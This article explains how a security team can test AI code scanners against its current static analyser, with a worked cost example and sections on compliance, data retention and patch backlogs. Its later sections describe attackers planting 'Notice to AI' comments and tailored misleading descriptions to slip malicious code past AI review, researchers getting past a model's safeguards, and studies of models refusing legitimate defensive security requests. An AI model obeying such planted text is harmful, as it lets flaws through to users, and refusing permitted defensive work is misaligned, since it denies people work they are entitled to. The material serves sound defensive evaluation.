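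Another survey supports the idea that buyers prefer bundles. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners across 14 countries in October and November 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's summary, 93% preferred to buy new security capabilities as part of a broader platform rather than as individual products. Darktrace sells such a platform, and it ran the survey before Claude Code Security existed. Respondents were probably thinking of established security vendors, so their answers don't show whether they would accept an AI laboratory's subscription as the platform.

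## How a security team can test a replacement on its own systems

Companies with a product to sell have run most of the comparisons so far, and they chose both the code and the scoring rules. A security team can avoid this bias by running a trial on its own code a few months before a licence comes up for renewal. The trial needs to identify what the team would lose by dropping the current product, which an overall accuracy score can't show.

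### Preparing the test code

The team starts by listing the jobs the current product does. Developers, auditors and the people who run the build system may rely on it in ways the security team has never noticed, so it should ask them. For a static analyser, the jobs and tests might look like this:

| Job | How to test a model on it |
|---|---|
| Find flaws in the whole codebase | Scan old versions that contain known flaws |
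| Stop a risky change before it goes live | Review past changes that introduced a flaw, and time each review |
| Confirm that a repair worked | Scan the code before and after the repair, several times each |
| Enforce coding standards | Plant violations of the company's own rules |
| Provide evidence for auditors | Show an auditor a sample report |

A model doesn't have to pass every test. If it finds flaws well but enforces coding standards unreliably, a free rule-based tool may be enough to enforce them.

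Next, the team collects flaws that people have confirmed in its software and restores the version of the code that contained each one. Penetration tests, customer reports and past incidents are good sources. If most of the flaws came from the current product's own alerts, that product would find nearly all of them again and look better than it is.

The team should test with flaws that became known after the model's training ended, because a model can score well from memory, as Claude Opus 4.8 probably did in the log-analysis competition. Private code reduces this risk, but an agent may still find the answer in the project itself. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that agents reviewing a code change look through the project's history and search the web. The team should delete any project history later than the version being tested, including the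 repair, and cut off the agent's internet access.

The test code also needs safe look-alikes, such as the repaired version of each vulnerable file. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 single files from open-source projects, and it flagged 95.7% of the 247 files with a known flaw. But it also flagged 88% of 250 files in which developers had repaired the flaw, usually by changing five lines or fewer. About 52% of the flagged files were therefore vulnerable, compared with 50% if it had flagged every file. A test with only vulnerable files would not have revealed this problem. Some of the repaired files may have contained other real flaws, and a newer model with access to the whole repository could do much better.

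Functions whose access check is in another file also make useful look-alikes, since they misled Claude Code in Semgrep's 2025 test.

### Running the scans and judging the reports

The team gives each scanner the same code and records the exact model version, prompt, settings and cost. It should scan the code several times with the model, deciding beforehand how many scans it would use in practice, and judge the model on the combined result and total cost of those scans.

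Another setup worth testing gives the model the static analyser's findings. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tried this on 100 short programs. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models caught 47% of the flaws they had missed without the findings. However, Thornton had checked beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in the test. On a company's own code, the analyser would miss many flaws and so give the model less help. In Snyk's test, giving Claude Code the analyser's findings didn't improve its recall.

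The people who triage the reports shouldn't know which tool produced each one. A colleague can remove the tools' names, shuffle the reports and put them all into one short format, because reviewers would easily recognise a model's long explanations. Reviewers record whether each flaw is real, how serious it is and how many minutes the decision took. A second person should check a sample of these decisions.

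A report should count as a detection only if it gives the right cause. Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files, but when Alexopoulos and colleagues read its explanations for those files, 46% described a different problem. The model had therefore identified at most about 52% of the known flaws. Reviewers should also record any real flaws missing from the known list, so that the scanner gets credit for finding them.

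Finally, the team counts how many of the known flaws both tools found, only one found, and neither found. The team can test alert-triage software the same way, using recorded alerts and past incidents instead of known flaws. The model triages the old alerts but cannot close any, and the team compares its output with what investigators eventually established.

### A worked example

Suppose the test code contains 100 known flaws. The static tool finds 40 and the model finds 45, including 20 that both find. Triaging each report takes a reviewer about 20 minutes, which costs $25 at $75 an hour. A team can replace these invented numbers with its own.

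| | Model | Static tool |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws found | 45 | 40 |
| Flaws that the other tool missed | 25 | 20 |
| Reports | 65 | 200 |
| Triage at $25 a report | $1,625 | $5,000 |
| Model run, or share of the licence | $300 | $1,000 |
| Total cost | $1,925 | $6,000 |
| Cost per flaw found | $43 | $150 |
| Cost per flaw that the other tool missed | $77 | $300 |

The model costs less per flaw found than the static tool ($43 compared with $150), but a team that drops the static tool loses 20 of the 65 flaws the two tools find together. If the team is going to run the model anyway, keeping the static tool costs $6,000, or $300 for each of those 20 flaws.

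Whether $300 is too much depends on what a missed flaw would cost. Suppose an attack on the company's payment service would cause $500,000 of damage, and attackers would exploit one in 1,000 missed flaws. Each missed flaw would then cost $500 on average, so the team should keep the static tool for the payment service. If an attack on an internal booking system would cause $50,000 of damage, each missed flaw would cost $50 on average at the same rate of exploitation, and the team should drop the tool there.

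Nobody knows these odds precisely, but the team only needs to judge whether they are above the break-even point. With damage of $500,000, the tool pays for itself if attackers would exploit more than about one in 1,700 of the flaws that only it finds. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, or one in 221. Those were public flaws, many in widely used software, so the rate for a company's private code could be much lower.

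The team may also be able to make the tool cheaper. A lower licence fee wouldn't help much, because triage accounts for $5,000 of the $6,000. Even if the tool were free, triage would cost $250 for each flaw it found that the model missed. If turning off the noisiest rules halved the number of reports but lost five of the 20 flaws, the cost per flaw would fall to $233. The team could instead spend the $6,000 on three more model runs, including triage. That would be better value if the extra runs found more than 20 of the 55 flaws that the first run missed.

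A trial of this size gives only rough answers. If the tools were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 25 to 20 more than half the time. With a different sample of 100 flaws, the number that only the static tool finds could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29, so each could cost between about $210 and $460 to find. These figures also apply only to a first scan. Once the team has repaired the 20 flaws, next year's licence fee will buy only the detection of flaws in new or changed code and any others that the tool's updated rules can now detect.

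### Instructions hidden in scanned code

Accuracy tests usually use code that wasn't written to deceive the scanner. Microsoft (2026) explains that tools reviewing a proposed change often put its title, description and comments into the model's prompt, even when an outsider wrote them. Some of these tools can also edit files, so a model misled by this text could do more damage than it would by missing a flaw.

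Attackers have already added comments to scripts to stop AI scanners from flagging them. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that a script uploaded to the company's hosting service contained thousands of lines of "Notice to AI" comments meant to make an automated check treat it as harmless. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script from an attack on a target in Ukraine, with a comment containing a request that models normally refuse. The attackers apparently hoped the scanner would refuse and stop before reading the malicious code. ESET, which sells security software, doesn't report whether the trick worked.

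A model that resists a fixed set of misleading comments may still fail against an attacker who adapts them. Thornton tested versions of each program that differed only in their comments, some of which falsely claimed that a security team had approved the code. These claims had no statistically significant effect on any of eight models, but Thornton didn't test attackers who adapt their text. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that standard misleading phrases failed. However, misleading descriptions adapted to the reviewing tool got 32 of 33 old flaws past AI review, and removing the descriptions restored detection in every affected case.

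Cloudflare tested seven models on 100 malicious scripts to see how misleading comments affected detection. Average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size had an even larger effect. The models detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes. A team with very large files should include some in its trial, although looking for malicious scripts is a different task from looking for mistakes in legitimate code.

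Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a scan, but Thornton found that doing so made weaker models miss more flaws, because accurate comments had helped them. A team can check which approach works better on its own code by adding misleading comments to some of the test files, then scanning the files with and without comments.

A scanner that reads outsiders' code should also have no passwords and no permission to change anything beyond its own report. Anthropic warns in its documentation for *claude-code-security-review*, a free tool that reviews proposed code changes, that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks", which use hidden instructions, and should be used only on trusted changes. A project that accepts code from strangers therefore needs another check.

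### Refused and rerouted requests

AI companies restrict the use of their models for security work because attackers also look for flaws. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in.

These restrictions also affect defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a US student cyber-defence competition. The models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an unattended agent may stop.

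Refusals depend heavily on the task and the version of the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The version for approved defenders answered 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. Ordinary code scanning is less restricted, but a team that wants working reproducers should include writing them in its trial.

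Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that customers can use Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to scan source code. If they ask for exploits, penetration testing or a scan of compiled programs, the system may send the request to the older Opus 4.8. The safety checks also cover every file the model reads, so the scanned code can trigger a switch. A switch could greatly affect the test results, since Opus 4.8 finds far fewer flaws. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting to GPT-5.2.

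Customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models have to set up this switching themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns an ordinary success code and the reason the model stopped. A script that checks only the success code could record an unfinished scan as a clean one, so the team should log which model produced each response and whether that response was complete.

Approved customers face fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. The company aims to decide on applications within seven business days, but it can later narrow or withdraw access. The program doesn't yet accept applications for scanners that a vendor's customers would use themselves, so buying a specialised product built on Claude may not avoid refusals. OpenAI does let several companies, including CrowdStrike and Cisco, build its less restricted models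 into their products.

### Withdrawn models and retained code

A team can also lose access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and led the company to cut off all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

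According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reason for the order was that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, with a stricter filter that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. A team that had tested the model in early June would therefore have needed to test it again.

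Other providers carry the same risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. The cheapest protection is to keep the test code and also run the trial on a second provider's model. A model that runs on the security team's own machines is harder for anyone to withdraw, though it may find fewer flaws.

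Running a model or a static analyser on the company's own machines keeps source code private. An outside provider may set stricter data conditions for its strongest models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Its verification program also requires data retention and human review of safety alerts by default, but some customers are exempt. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

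The scan results may be more sensitive than the code, because they can list unrepaired flaws with instructions for triggering them. Before the trial, the team should find out what the provider keeps, how long it keeps it and who can read it. If the contract forbids sending certain code to the provider, the trial should exclude that code too, or it will overstate what the model could cover in practice.

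### Scans that a rule requires

Some companies have to keep a product even if a model finds more flaws. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires many businesses that handle card payments to have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) says these businesses need a passing scan at least every three months. The vendor must use the scanning product that the council has approved, so a scan by the same vendor with a different product may not count.

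The standard lets companies meet some requirements with their own methods, but this requirement "is not eligible for the customized approach", according to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed*. So a company can't substitute a general model for the approved scan, however well the model performs. The rule covers network scanning, so it doesn't stop the company from replacing its static analyser.

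An external scan passes only if it finds no vulnerability with a severity score of 4.0 or higher out of 10. The PCI Security Standards Council also says a company would need to show passing scans for each of the previous four quarters, for both its internal and external systems. If a scanner's findings changed from run to run, a system could pass by luck.

In other audits, the auditor may not name a vendor but may still expect a repeatable check. The team should ask before the trial whether a model's report would be acceptable. If the team saves the prompt, the model version and a log of the scan, it can at least show what it did.

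### The work that grows when scanning gets cheaper

In the worked example, triage accounts for 84% of the model's cost. If running the model were free, the cost per flaw would fall only from $43 to $36. Cheaper scanning matters mostly because it encourages a team to scan more code, which creates more work for other people.

Suppose the team scans ten applications like the one in the example. The model would produce 650 reports and find 450 real flaws. At 20 minutes a report, triage would take one person about 27 working days. If each repair took half a day, one developer would need 225 working days to fix all the flaws. Hiring more reviewers would only move the backlog to the developers, as happened when open-source maintainers received reports of more flaws than they could repair.

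Patches also have to reach the running systems. According to eWeek, Anthropic cautioned that a fix in an open-source project doesn't mean its users have installed it. Companies need an accurate list of where they run the affected code, tests that show whether a patch breaks anything, and people who can release it. CSIS expects demand to grow for tools that coordinate this kind of work, and for dynamic testing, which can help show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on a live system.

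Few teams can fix every flaw at once, so they have to choose which to fix first. eWeek recommends two public resources: a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited, and a scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw. Both cover only publicly registered vulnerabilities, so a team has to do its own ranking of the flaws in its private code.

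A team can decide how fast to scan by measuring the time from a confirmed report to a fix on the running system. If that time grows when the team scans more code, the extra scans are mainly adding to the backlog, and the team would do better to spend the money on patching and deployment.
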